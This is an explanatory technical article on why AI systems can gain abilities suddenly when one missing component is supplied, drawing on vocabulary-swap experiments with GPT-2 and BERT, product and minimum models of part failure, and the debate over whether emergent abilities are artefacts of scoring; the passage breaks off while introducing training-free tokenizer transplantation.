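# Abrupt capability jumps in AI when a missing component is supplied

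## What it means for a model to gain an ability suddenly

An AI system can become far more capable when its developers supply a single missing part. That part may be a vocabulary, a connection to a camera, a working memory or a stage of training. Such cases give evidence about what the rest of the system could already do. They also make forecasting harder, because studying only the incomplete system reveals little of what the complete one will do.

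An experiment with GPT-2, an English language model that OpenAI released in 2019, is a fairly clean example. To make it write Dutch, de Vries and Nissim (2020), in *As Good as New*, replaced its English vocabulary with a Dutch one and left the layers that do the main computation unchanged. The numbers representing the Dutch entries started out random, so at first the model could only produce noise. The researchers then trained only those numbers, on about 13 gigabytes of Dutch text. Afterwards the model wrote sentences such as "Ik heb niets gedaan om mijn moeder te helpen" ("I have done nothing to help my mother"). It also made mistakes, such as using English word order in some sentences where Dutch requires a different one.

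The researchers measured the change with perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text. Lower is better, and a model that gave equal probability to all 30,000 entries in the Dutch vocabulary would score 30,000. A larger GPT-2, using Dutch entries that they had converted mathematically from the small model, scored about five trillion because it gave almost no probability to the words that actually came next. One further pass of training, again on the Dutch entries alone, lowered the score to 52.69.

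### How a language model reads and writes

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, instead of handling letters directly. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text into tokens and looks each one up in the vocabulary, the fixed list of tokens the model can read or write. The vocabulary includes very short pieces, so a tokenizer can usually represent any text, but it splits text into many pieces when the vocabulary has few tokens for that language.

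Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it inside the model. The small GPT-2 uses 768 numbers per token. The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers, in a sequence that *Model-Aware Tokenizer Transfer* (2025) sets out briefly. Attention layers mix in information from the surrounding context, and feed-forward layers transform each token's numbers separately. Out of the top of the stack comes a final list of numbers, *h*. The model compares *h* with the embedding *E(t)* of every token *t* in the vocabulary, and turns the resulting scores into probabilities:

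score(t) = E(t) · h

p(t) = exp(score(t) / T) / Σ exp(score(u) / T)

The sum runs over every token *u* in the vocabulary, and the temperature *T* controls how much chance unlikely tokens get. Software around the model picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

Embeddings therefore represent the input tokens and also score the possible output tokens, as *Zero-Shot Tokenizer Transfer* (2024) points out. GPT-2 uses one table for both, so random entries for Dutch tokens ruin both its input and its predictions. The layers in between operate on lists of numbers, whatever the language, so changing only the embeddings can have a large effect.

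Developers can add a component, meaning a separable part of the system, at several points. For the main training run, they choose the vocabulary and the text, and training sets the weights, which are the numbers inside the network. This produces a base model, which has been trained only to predict text. The next stage, post-training, includes instruction tuning, which uses examples of requests and good replies, and reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well.

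Other components are added later, as files. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) stores a change to the weights in compact form. *Tina* (2025), a project that trained such files for a 1.5-billion-weight model, lists modularity as one of their advantages, because an operator can switch reasoning behaviour on or off without keeping several full copies of the model. Embeddings can be supplied in the same way. *Facilitating large language model Russian adaptation with Learned Embedding Propagation* (2024) describes moving embeddings for a new language into a copy of the model already fine-tuned for another task. It warns that simply swapping the embeddings may leave them misaligned with the model's layers. An adapter is a small trained module that translates one network's output into a form another can use, for instance from an image network to a language model.

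The last part is the harness, the software that passes the model its inputs, keeps its history and carries out its actions. Developers can add a search tool or a notebook to the harness without changing the model's weights.

### Capabilities, jumps and discontinuities

A capability is what a system can reliably do under stated conditions, which include its inputs, its outputs and the surrounding software, or harness. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) propose a narrower definition, in which a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". They put "tried" in quotation marks because they do not assume that models are agents. They count only the function that turns tokens into scores as the model, and treat the tokenizer, the procedure for picking tokens and the rest of the software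 as background conditions. On their view, a better harness changes those conditions but not the model's capabilities. Predicting what a deployed system will do requires the wider definition, because people use the model and its harness together.

A system has a latent ability when it contains the internal machinery for that ability but does not show it in ordinary use. Elicitation means getting the system to show the ability through prompting, light training or better surrounding software.

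A jump is a large change in measured performance caused by one addition. Its size depends heavily on the starting point. De Vries and Nissim tried four ways of converting their Dutch embeddings for the larger GPT-2. The starting perplexities ranged from 294 to five trillion, but after one pass of training all four were between 47 and 57. The jumps differed in size mainly because some conversions had damaged the model more than others before training.

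A discontinuity can only be identified by comparison with a history of earlier progress. The standard measure comes from *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, an essay by the research group AI Impacts (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly a system with the breadth of human ability). A discontinuity occurs when one advance pushes a metric well above the level expected from past progress, and its size is the number of years of past progress that would have produced the same improvement. If a score had been rising by 20 points a year and a single advance put it 100 points above the trend, the discontinuity would be five years. Even a very steep trend contains no discontinuity if it was just as steep before.

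AI Impacts illustrates the measure with computer chess, where an advance in 2007 represented a bit over five years of progress at previous rates. Its later case study, *Historic trends in chess AI*, uses ratings from the Swedish Chess Computer Association and gives a four-year discontinuity in 2008. Such estimates can differ because somebody has to decide which past points to extrapolate from, and AI Impacts says that it uses judgment to do so. A figure of "five years" is therefore best read as approximate. For comparison, Grace (2020) found only ten events in 37 technological trends that each represented more than a century of earlier progress.

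Measuring a jump in years of progress doesn't work for metrics that start at zero. When the first Xootr scooter left the factory, the number in the world went from zero to one, which counts as infinitely many years of progress in one step. AI Impacts sets such cases aside because every metric that starts at zero has exactly one such jump. It also argues that when a first appearance matters, some broader metric with a longer history should move as well, such as the number of scooters in general or transport per dollar.

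That check makes the GPT-2 case much less dramatic. GPT-2's ability in Italian, the other language in the experiment, went from nothing to usable text, which was a huge jump for that model. But other researchers had already trained an Italian GPT-2 from scratch, and when native speakers rated sentences from both models, their ratings showed no significant difference. The broader metric, the quality of machine-written Italian, therefore hardly changed. Because one system can jump without affecting the field's trend, a forecaster who hears of a sudden gain has to ask which of the two changed.

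### Revealed, completed or taught

When a system starts to communicate after one addition, the addition may have done one of three things. It may have *revealed* an ability that was already whole, as when a better prompt gets a correct answer out of a model that had been rambling. It may have *completed* an ability whose other parts existed but could not work without the missing one. Or it may have *taught* the ability by supplying most of what the task requires.

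We can tell whether an addition supplied an ability or unlocked one the model already had by comparing the information in the addition, whether parameters, examples or instructions, with the information the ability requires. If a model fails at school mathematics until a few hundred bytes are added, the addition is too small to have supplied the mathematics.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, turn this comparison into a formal measure. They define the complexity of a task *T* at performance level δ as the length of the shortest program that reaches that level:

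C(T, δ) = the minimum length of P, over all programs P that score at least δ on T

They then define C(T, δ | θ), the same minimum when the program may also use a trained model with weights θ. The difference between the two is the information the model already contains about the task. The "program" includes everything added to the model: the prompt, the training examples or the weight changes, plus the code that applies them. Standard software libraries are not counted.

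The base models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. A program of only 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the score of the largest, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. For English-to-French translation, 3,992 bits raised the smaller Olmo3-7B from 22.63 to 34.43 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. (These are compressed sizes. The model helps decompress any prompt or training examples in a program, so text it can predict well takes few bits.) The gains depended on what the models had already learned in training. On a copy of Olmo3-7B with random weights, the same methods scored at most 1.1% on GSM8K, compared with 67.6% with the trained weights.

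*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning updates, often smaller than a kilobyte, came close to the results of retraining all the weights, though only in large models. Other kinds of training did not do as well.

Nobody can compute the shortest program, so every length the test measures is an upper bound. A tiny addition with a large effect is strong evidence that the machinery was already there, but a large addition is much weaker evidence that it was missing, because a shorter one might have worked and because file size overstates content. Vergara-Browne and colleagues note that an update of just one bit per weight to a model with three billion weights takes up about a hundred times more space than their whole mathematics training set. They also cannot measure what a task requires without a model, so that side of the comparison depends on controls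 and judgment.

The size of an added component also doesn't show whether it reveals an ability the model already had or completes one it lacked, since a missing part can be as small as a hint. One test is whether any prompt could have produced the ability without the new component. *LLM Capability Limits* (Liu, 2026), a preprint by a master's student, states the limiting case as a theorem. If two situations give a system identical input, further reasoning cannot tell them apart, and when the two are equally common and call for opposite answers, accuracy cannot exceed one half. Only new input can raise that limit. Components with the same name can differ in this respect. A search tool that re-sorts documents the system already holds helps it use what it has, while one that fetches an unseen document can give it new information.

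The Dutch GPT-2 best fits "completed", though it also involved some teaching. The 30,000 added embeddings, of 768 numbers each, total about 23 million numbers, or some 46 megabytes at 16 bits per number, which is far too much to call a hint. These embeddings supplied the Dutch vocabulary, while the frozen layers still did all the combining of words in context, using weights learned from English text.

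No one could have learned this from fluent output alone, because a model can produce the same sentence whether its ability was revealed, completed or taught. Fluency is also a narrow test. Harding and Sharadin insist that a claim about ability must specify a set of trials and a condition for success. Testing someone on Yuan-dynasty vases, for example, shows little about whether they can spot Ming forgeries unless the two are alike. The Dutch and Italian raters judged whether a human could have written a sentence, and a model can pass that test but still fail to answer a simple question in Dutch.

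Broken output can make a model seem to know much less than it does. *In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs* (Smith, Dakhran and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of training the embeddings after a model's vocabulary was enlarged. One trained only the new entries, and the other trained the old entries too. When the old entries were also trained, the score on a coding test fell from 43.9 to 1.8, and the share of outputs free of endless repetition fell from 0.92 to 0.19. Yet both versions scored 61.3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

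Even so, a good multiple-choice score does not show that a model that writes broken text has kept all its other abilities. In a related experiment, Smith and colleagues continued training a model on mostly English text, and its writing again got worse while its MMLU scores held steady. But its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that demands more reasoning, dropped from 30.7 to 20.6.

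## Why one missing part can hold back all the others

GPT-2's frozen layers were no use for writing Dutch until the model had Dutch embeddings. Once it had them, the quality of its Dutch depended on how good the frozen layers already were. The same happens in any system that works only when all of its parts do. Two simple models roughly estimate the jump when the last part arrives. One multiplies the parts' success rates, and the other takes the lowest.

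### Multiplying the parts

The product model comes from economics. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, studied production in which a mistake in any one task can ruin the result. The title refers to the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because one kind, the O-rings, malfunctioned at the launch temperature.

Kremer gives each worker a quality *q*, the share of the product's full value that survives that worker's task on average. A *q* of 0.95 can mean that the worker ruins one product in twenty, or that every product loses 5% of its value. Leaving aside capital and the size of the firm, expected output is proportional to

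q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Suppose an AI system needs all five of its parts to work. Four of them work 95% of the time and the fifth works 2% of the time, so the system succeeds in 1.6% of attempts. Raising the fifth part to 95% raises the system's success rate to 77%. If the other four worked only half the time, the same improvement would raise the success rate from about 0.1% to 6%.

The gain from improving one part is the size of the improvement multiplied by the success rates of all the other parts. The gain is 0.93 × 0.81, or 76 percentage points, in the strong system and 0.93 × 0.06, or 6 points, in the weak one. Kremer uses this property to explain why firms with highly skilled workers in every job but one will bid the most for a skilled worker to fill the last job.

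The order in which the parts improve affects how progress looks, but not where the system ends up. In the table, four parts start at 0.5 and one starts at 0.02, and they rise to 0.95 one at a time.

| Parts raised so far | Success if the weakest part goes first | Success if the weakest part goes last |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 5.9% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 11% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 21% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 41% | 1.6% |
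| 5 | 77% | 77% |

When the weakest part is improved last, the first four improvements together add only 1.5 points. On a 100-question test, that means getting one or two answers right instead of none, which an evaluator could easily attribute to chance. The fifth improvement then adds 76 points, but only because the other four have already been made.

The fifth part multiplies success by 47.5 whenever it is added, so adding it early or late would produce jumps of equal height on a logarithmic chart. But only the late addition takes the system from nearly useless to mostly reliable.

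A large late jump requires the other parts to keep improving while the missing one hides their value. Kremer's model gives a reason to doubt that they always will. In his example, if the quality of every worker in two tasks, say machine maintenance and accounting, fell by half, output would fall by 75%. The return to skill in every other job would fall by the same proportion, so people in those jobs would have less reason to train. Similarly, a developer who looked only at the final score would see little point in improving parts that a missing one was holding back. Developers need some other reason to improve those parts. GPT-2's layers, for example, were good because OpenAI had trained them to predict English.

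### Taking the weakest part

In the minimum model, the system's success rate is that of its worst part. Adding the missing part would raise the example system's rate from 2% to 95%, or to 50% if the other four parts worked half the time. Improving any part except the worst has no effect, so a test of the whole system would not show progress in the others.

The better model depends on whether the parts fail on the same occasions. If their failures are independent, the success rates multiply. If the failures overlap completely, so that the worst part fails whenever any other part does, the system's success rate equals that of its worst part, which is the highest possible rate for a system that needs every part. If the parts never fail together, the system's success rate falls slightly below the product. For example, a system with five parts that each work 95% of the time would succeed 75% of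 the time if the parts never failed together, 77% if their failures were independent, and 95% if their failures overlapped completely.

Neither model fits a system with backups. Kremer gives the example of two pilots on an airplane, one ready to take over if the other fails. A good first pilot makes the second pilot's skill less valuable, which is the opposite of what happens in the product model. Similarly, if an AI system can already reach the same answer in two ways, adding a third would probably change little.

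### An image generator that learned colour last

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, saw this kind of dependence develop in a small diffusion model, a network that makes images by removing noise step by step. They trained it on 5,000 images of simple shapes, each a circle or a triangle, red or blue, and large or small. A three-digit code specified which properties the model should draw.

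The training images covered four of the eight possible combinations, and the researchers tested whether the model could draw the rest. The hardest was the small blue triangle, which differed from every combination in the training set by at least two properties. For each picture, three classifiers, one for each property, estimated the probability that the property was correct. The researchers multiplied the three probabilities to get an accuracy score.

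By the fourth pass through the training data, the model was drawing roughly the right shapes and sizes. But until about the tenth pass it drew mostly in red, the more common colour in the training set. Around the twentieth, it began to produce blue in combinations one property away from those it had seen. Colour held back its accuracy on small blue triangles until around the fortieth pass, when that accuracy rose suddenly.

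Part of this result follows from the scoring, because Okawa and colleagues defined accuracy as a product, which was bound to stay low while any one factor was low. An additive score for the same pictures, which credited each property separately, suggested smooth progress. The multiplied score is more sensible here, though, because a red triangle does not satisfy a request for a blue one. The colour classifier's results also show that the model learned to change colour late, regardless of how the scores are combined.

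The researchers also worked out a simplified version of the process. Suppose that a task needs *n* separate abilities, that the model has a probability *p* of learning each one at every step of training, and that it never forgets. The probability that it can do the whole task after *t* steps is

P = (1 − (1 − p)ᵗ)ⁿ

With *p* at 0.05, the probability of having any one ability is 64% after 20 steps and 95% after 60. For a task that needs ten abilities, the probability of having them all rises from 1% to 62% between steps 20 and 60. The waiting time grows slowly as tasks require more abilities. The model has an even chance of managing a task that needs one ability after 14 steps, ten abilities after 53, and a hundred after 97. So if a model is learning many basic abilities at once, many complex tasks can become possible at about the same time.

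The pattern held only partly when the team trained a model on celebrity photographs, with gender, smiling and hair colour as the three properties. The model learned one unseen combination before it had mastered the training examples. The researchers attribute this to an imbalance of men and women in the data. They also warn against applying their conclusions directly to large models.

Another of their experiments suggests that supplying a missing part does not always fix a system. They trained a model on four combinations chosen so that it confused one digit of the code with "small triangle". They then continued training on a combination it had not seen, but it still drew small triangles where it should have drawn circles. When they added the circles to the training data, the new examples overwrote what the model had already learned about shape and colour. This result conflicts with the product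 model's assumption that adding a part leaves the others unchanged.

### Jumps that come from scoring

A score can also jump when no part is missing. Suppose a correct answer is 30 tokens long and a test gives credit only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right 90% of the time produces a perfect answer 4% of the time. At 99% per token, it does so 74% of the time. The formula is the same as Kremer's, but each factor is now the chance of getting one token right, and all the factors have improved a little.

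This possibility is central to a dispute about *emergent abilities*. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) used the term for abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack, and collected dozens of examples. On a test of simple arithmetic, the scores of GPT-3 models stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations, in a model with 13 billion weights. On MMLU, the multiple-choice test of general knowledge, models with about 10 billion weights or fewer did no better than guessing, while those with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

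*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), cites an especially steep rise in three-digit addition. A model with 6 billion weights got 1% of the answers right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. If we treat each answer as three digits that the model gets right or wrong independently, those scores correspond to 22%, 43% and 93% per digit. That rise is much less steep, particularly as the largest model was 13 times the size of the next one.

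Wei and colleagues warned that exact-match scoring could make a series of small improvements look like a sudden one. For six tasks, they measured cross-entropy loss, which depends on how much probability a model gives to the correct text. The loss improved with model size even among small models whose scores stayed flat. But they thought the scoring method explained only part of the pattern, because jumps also appeared in classification tasks, which don't require a long answer.

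Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, went further and argued that the choice of score was the main cause. They started from the observation that loss tends to fall smoothly as models grow. If *N* is the number of weights, *c* is a positive constant and α is a negative one, the probability of getting a single token right is

p(N) = exp(−(N/c)^α)

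For an answer *K* tokens long, two ways of scoring the same outputs give approximately

exact match = p(N)ᴷ

number of wrong tokens = K × (1 − p(N))

The first curve stays near zero and then climbs steeply, while the second changes gradually. The calculation assumes that errors on different tokens are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that this is untrue but found the results matched the published jumps reasonably well.

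"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reports tests of four sizes of GPT-3 on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. When only perfect answers counted, performance on the longer answers jumped as model size increased. Scoring the same outputs by how many tokens would have to change to correct them showed steady improvement instead. A larger set of test questions showed that even the small models got some answers exactly right more often than chance would predict, which earlier tests had been too small to detect.

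Most of the published examples came from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed there appeared under just two scores, exact match and a multiple-choice grade that gives full marks if the model puts the most probability on the right option and nothing otherwise. The jumps disappeared when they rescored some of the multiple-choice tasks for LaMDA, a family of Google models, with the Brier score, which measures the squared error in the model's probabilities. They also made image networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a sufficiently harsh score.

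Schaeffer told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that there was no evidence that "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts". But exact-match scoring counts an answer as correct only if every part is right, so the chance of a correct answer is the product of the chances of getting each part right. The score can therefore jump while each part improves slowly.

### Replies to the metric argument

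Berti and colleagues think the GPT-3 experiments show less than Schaeffer's team claimed. They argue that counting wrong tokens is a poor measure of arithmetic, because an answer of 2724 instead of 9724 has only one wrong digit but is off by 7,000. They also object that the chart showing smooth improvement in exact-match accuracy uses a logarithmic scale. On the longer answers, accuracy rose from under 10% to nearly 100% between the last two model sizes, which most people would call a jump. They have a point, but it does not affect the claim that the rise was predictable from the accuracy on single tokens.

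Their other complaint is about the survey of BIG-Bench scores. Part of the survey used a formula that divides the total rise in performance by the typical step between models, and counted a result as emergent only if the ratio exceeded 100. Models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would have a ratio of only 8.5. This objection doesn't apply to the 92% figure, which came from examples that people had labelled by hand.

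Jumps that appear even in continuous scores are more serious evidence against the metric argument. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) tested models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights at many points in their training. On MMLU and a similar Chinese test, accuracy stayed near chance until the model's loss on its training text fell below a certain level, and then improved. The Brier score and the probability of the correct answer began to improve at the same level of loss. Schaeffer's team had found that jumps disappeared under the Brier score, but they used different models and tasks, so a continuous score evidently removes only some jumps.

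Berti and colleagues describe a study in which Gu and colleagues (2025) trained models on a mixture of web pages and invented biographies. The models' knowledge of the biographies changed abruptly at a certain model size, and also at a certain proportion of biographies in the mixture. Both changes appeared in the loss, so all-or-nothing scoring cannot have caused them.

Evidence from translation is weaker than it looks. Several researchers have pointed to a sudden rise in French-to-English translation scores under BLEU, a metric that gives partial credit. But BLEU rewards matching runs of up to four words, and a run matches only if every word in it does, so the score still involves some of the same multiplication.

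Other studies suggest that capabilities improve gradually. Sun and Wang (2025) analysed two sets of public results, covering 1,186 and 4,569 models, and found no sharp transition on any of twelve tests. This is good evidence about the field as a whole but weaker evidence about single systems, because if each family of models had its threshold at a different size, averaging over them would hide the thresholds. Zhao and colleagues (2026) add that identical models can fall on either side of a jump depending on the random numbers used in training.

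Some limits come from a model's structure. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes an artificial retrieval task that a transformer, the standard type of language model, can solve only if it has enough layers for the task's difficulty. A model with one layer too few lacks a necessary part, and changing how its answers are scored cannot make up for that. It is unclear how many ordinary tasks have such strict requirements.

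Another response is that performance curves are the wrong evidence for emergence. Krakauer and colleagues (2025) argue that a claim of emergence needs an identified mechanism inside the model, whether the curve is smooth or abrupt. In *Emergence*, a review covering physics, biology and computing, McKenzie (2025) similarly defines an emergent property as one that the parts lack. He notes that nobody has established that such properties must appear discontinuously. These arguments clarify what counts as emergence, but forecasters still need to know when performance will change.

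### Jumps that remain after rescoring

The jump in the Dutch GPT-2 shows up in perplexity, which is a continuous score. Even the logarithm of perplexity, the loss that Schaeffer's team started from, fell from 29 to 4 in the larger model. Their metric argument is about families of models in which accuracy on each token rises gradually with size. When a developer supplies a missing component, one of the factors can itself go from almost nothing to normal.

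Partial credit makes such a jump look smaller. In the five-part example, the average success rate of the parts rises from 0.76 to 0.95 when the fifth one arrives, while the success rate of the whole rises from 1.6% to 77%. The average also shows earlier progress that the final score hid, rising from 0.40 to 0.76 as the other four parts improve. An evaluator who could test each part separately would foresee much of the jump, but this is often impossible because some parts produce nothing measurable without the others. For example, nobody could have scored GPT-2's layers on Dutch text before the model had a way to process it.

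Wei and colleagues also list techniques that helped only once models reached around 100 billion weights. One was asking a model to write out its reasoning step by step. Another was instruction tuning, which made models with 8 billion weights or fewer worse. The product model predicts that an addition will help a stronger system more, but it does not explain why an addition would harm a weaker one. These size thresholds were also not fixed. Other researchers soon produced instruction-following in a model with 11 billion weights and a different architecture, and then in one with 1.3 billion.

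It can be hard to tell whether a failing model lacks a component or is just too small. GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the cause might be its architecture, which reads text only in one direction. But PaLM, a later Google model that also reads in one direction, passed the test once it reached 540 billion weights. Size doesn't explain every failure, though. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, a version of PaLM with 62 billion weights succeeded where two larger models from other families had failed. Wei and colleagues mention better training data and a vocabulary that splits numbers into digits as possible reasons, but nobody had tested each difference separately.

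For many tasks, only complete success is worth anything. A telephone number with one wrong digit reaches the wrong person, and one wrong token can stop a program from running. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) makes the related point that the dispute is partly about how well a score reflects real mastery of a task. If a user needs all 30 tokens to be right, the rise from 4% to 74% is a real change in what the system can do for them, even though accuracy per token helps predict when that change will come.

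The same arithmetic applies to actions. A system that must complete 30 steps in a row, and gets each one right 90% of the time, will finish 4% of its tasks. Suppose a developer adds a checker that notices every failed step and allows one more attempt, which also succeeds 90% of the time. Each step now succeeds 99% of the time, and the system finishes 74% of its tasks. Real checkers miss some errors, and a second attempt often repeats the first mistake, so the actual gain would be smaller. But a single addition like this improves every step without changing the model's weights.

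## How a new vocabulary lets a model use another language

Most current tokenizers build their vocabularies by byte-pair encoding (BPE). They start with the 256 possible bytes, the units in which computers store text, and repeatedly merge the most common neighbouring pair in a sample of text into a longer token. Common English words soon become single tokens. A letter of Odia, a language of eastern India, takes up three bytes. If the sample contained very little Odia, the tokenizer doesn't merge these bytes, so every letter becomes three tokens.

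Shravan (2026) measured the effect in *BrahmicTokenizer-131K*. Tekken, a tokenizer from the French company Mistral, has about 131,000 tokens but none in Odia script. It splits the Odia for "Odia is the official language of Odisha state" into 99 tokens. A tokenizer of the same size, to which Shravan added 725 Odia tokens, splits it into 21. Llama 3.1, a model from Meta, averages 16.78 tokens per Odia word and 1.24 per English word.

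A model can take in only a limited number of tokens at once, known as its context window. With Llama's tokenizer, a window of 8,000 tokens holds about 6,450 English words but only 480 Odia words. The same message also takes more computation to process in Odia because it uses more tokens.

Long sequences of tokens can also make the output worse. To write an average Odia word, Llama has to get about 17 tokens right. If it got each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others, it would write 84% of Odia words correctly, compared with 99% of English words. The real difference is probably smaller because some bytes are easy to predict, such as the first byte of each Odia letter, which is always the same. Shravan compared tokenizers without training any models, so his figures don't show how much quality suffers. *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (Purason, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025)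 cites research that associates more efficient tokenization with better results on language tasks, but this doesn't establish that the tokenization caused the improvement.

### Adding the tokens

The usual way to extend a vocabulary is to train a second tokenizer on the new language and append whichever of its tokens the old one lacks. Some of these additions are useless because BPE applies its merges in a fixed order. If the old tokenizer splits "information" into "inform" and "ation", adding "infor" and "mation" changes nothing, since the tokenizer never reaches them. When Purason and colleagues added 32,000 tokens to Llama 3's tokenizer this way, an average of 10.2% of them were unreachable across 70 languages. They got better results by resuming the old tokenizer's BPE training on text in the new language, which left no unreachable tokens.

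A developer can instead replace the whole vocabulary, or remove some tokens to make room for others. Shravan removed the tokens for nine other scripts, including Chinese, Arabic and Cyrillic, so his tokenizer handles Odia better than the original but handles Russian worse.

Each new token needs an embedding, and many models keep separate embeddings for input and output. For 10,000 new tokens in a model that uses 4,096 numbers per token, the addition comes to

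10,000 × 4,096 × 2 = 81,920,000 numbers

That is about 1.2% of a model with 7 billion weights, or 164 megabytes at 16 bits per number. The share can be much larger in small models. Purason and colleagues note that 170 million of the 270 million weights in the smallest version of Google's Gemma 3 are embeddings.

### Choosing the starting embeddings

New embeddings can start as random numbers, as they did in the Dutch GPT-2. A simple improvement is to start each new token's embedding at the average of the embeddings of the pieces the old tokenizer would have split it into. If those pieces were "inform" and "ation", a new token for "information" would start halfway between them. Purason and colleagues report that this method competes well with more complicated ones. But an average ignores the order of the pieces, and it is likely to be least useful for a script that the old tokenizer splits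 into bytes, such as Odia, because every word would start as a mix of embeddings from the same few dozen bytes.

Sharthak, Pahalwan and colleagues (2025), in *Achieving Tokenizer Flexibility in Language Models through Heuristic Adaptation and Supertoken Learning*, add information about meaning. They use a separate model to judge which old tokens resemble the new one, and combine two weighted averages:

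new embedding = (1 − w) × average of its old pieces + w × average of similar old tokens

The weight *w* sets the balance between them. Before any training, this method increased perplexity less than plain averaging did, in some cases about half as much. Sharthak and colleagues expected that discarding the least similar tokens would improve the results further, but it made them worse.

Another approach treats the two vocabularies as two languages and builds a dictionary between them. *TokAlign++* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) matches tokens that play similar roles in text, then starts each new token with the embedding of its closest match. The hypernetwork method in *Zero-Shot Tokenizer Transfer* instead trains a second network to predict the embeddings. For a model with 2.8 billion weights, Li and colleagues put the training time for that network at 661 GPU hours, whereas their own matching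 took less than two hours on an ordinary server.

The embeddings that new tokens start with can make a large difference. Li and colleagues replaced the vocabulary of that model, from the mostly English Pythia family, with Gemma's. The original model averaged 55.0% on six English tests. When the unfamiliar tokens started with random embeddings, the average was 35.5% after further training. With matched embeddings, it was 53.9% after a fifth as much GPU time.

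Further training can adjust the new embeddings alone or the whole model. Pethkar, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory as a Markov Matrix*, give a theoretical argument for adjusting only the new embeddings. They prove that if a new token behaves like a combination of *s* old tokens, the number of examples needed to learn it grows in proportion to *s* and hardly depends on the size of the old vocabulary. A synonym for a known word should be quick to learn. Adjusting only the new embeddings also leaves the model's predictions for old text unchanged.

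The proof assumes that a new token never follows an old token or another new one. This simplification is reasonable for adding a few technical terms, but in a new language the new tokens constantly follow one another. Pethkar and colleagues relaxed this assumption in experiments with Spanish, German and Arabic, and reported little or no forgetting.

### Learning a task in English and doing it in other languages

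In 2019, the best multilingual models could learn a task from English examples and then do it in other languages. Researchers generally credited the fact that these models had trained on all the languages together, with one shared vocabulary. Artetxe, Ruder and Yogatama (2019), in *On the Cross-lingual Transferability of Monolingual Representations*, tested this explanation by removing both conditions. They used BERT, a model that fills in hidden words instead of continuing a text, and proceeded in four steps:

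1. They trained the model on English Wikipedia.
2. They froze its layers and trained a new set of embeddings, from scratch, on Wikipedia in a second language.
3. They put the English embeddings back, froze them, and trained the layers to do a task using labelled English examples.
4. They swapped in the second language's embeddings and tested the model in that language.

The layers therefore never trained on text in the second language, and the model received no examples of the task in that language. In one of the tests, XNLI, the model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, so guessing would score 33%. In another, XQuAD, it has to find the answer to a question in a paragraph. The XQuAD score, F1, measures how much the model's answer overlaps with the correct one.

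| Model | XNLI accuracy, average of 15 languages | XQuAD F1, average of 11 languages |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen English layers, new token embeddings | 67.8 | 61.1 |
| The same, with new position embeddings | 69.1 | 56.8 |
| The same, with noise added during task training | 70.0 | 57.8 |
| The same, with small trained modules between layers | 69.5 | 66.8 |
| Trained jointly on English and one other language | 71.1 | 67.0 |
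| Trained jointly on 15 languages, 200,000 tokens | 70.5 | 65.7 |
| Trained jointly on 15 languages, 32,000 tokens | 65.0 | 54.5 |
| Word mapping | 60.1 | 39.5 |

The basic version's average score on XNLI came within 3.3 points of the best jointly trained model's. The averages include English, but leaving it out lowers the basic version's score only from 67.8 to 66.7. Layers trained on English had evidently learned something about sentences that also applied to languages as different as Chinese and Arabic.

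For the word-mapping model, Artetxe and colleagues first trained word embeddings for each language separately, lined them up with the English ones mathematically, and then trained BERT on top. This worked well for sorting news stories by topic, where a few keywords may be enough, but poorly on the harder tests. New embeddings were much more useful when the researchers trained them through the frozen layers, which adjusted the embeddings to what those layers could use.

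Vocabulary size also mattered. The model trained on 15 languages gained 5.5 points on XNLI when its vocabulary grew from 32,000 tokens to 200,000, probably because the languages had been sharing too few tokens.

In the first section's terms, this is a completed ability. English examples taught the model the task, and the new embeddings let it apply what it had learned. Swapping the embeddings takes almost no time, so the jump looks sudden to anyone who sees only the swap, but producing them took 250,000 training steps per language, as many as the original English training.

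Gogoulou, Ekgren and colleagues later found a similar benefit without freezing the layers. In *Cross-lingual Transfer of Monolingual Models* (2021), they took four models, each trained on a different language other than English, and continued training them on English. On GLUE, a collection of English comprehension tests, all four outperformed a model trained on English from scratch.

### Transplanting a vocabulary without training

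If two models arrange their embeddings in similar ways, a developer may be able to copy a vocabulary from one to the other without training. Goddard and Fernandes Neto (2025), in *Training-Free Tokenizer Transplantation via Orthogonal Matching Pursuit*, tried this with an algorithm from signal processing. A base model receives the vocabulary of a donor model and keeps its own embeddings for the tokens that both models have.

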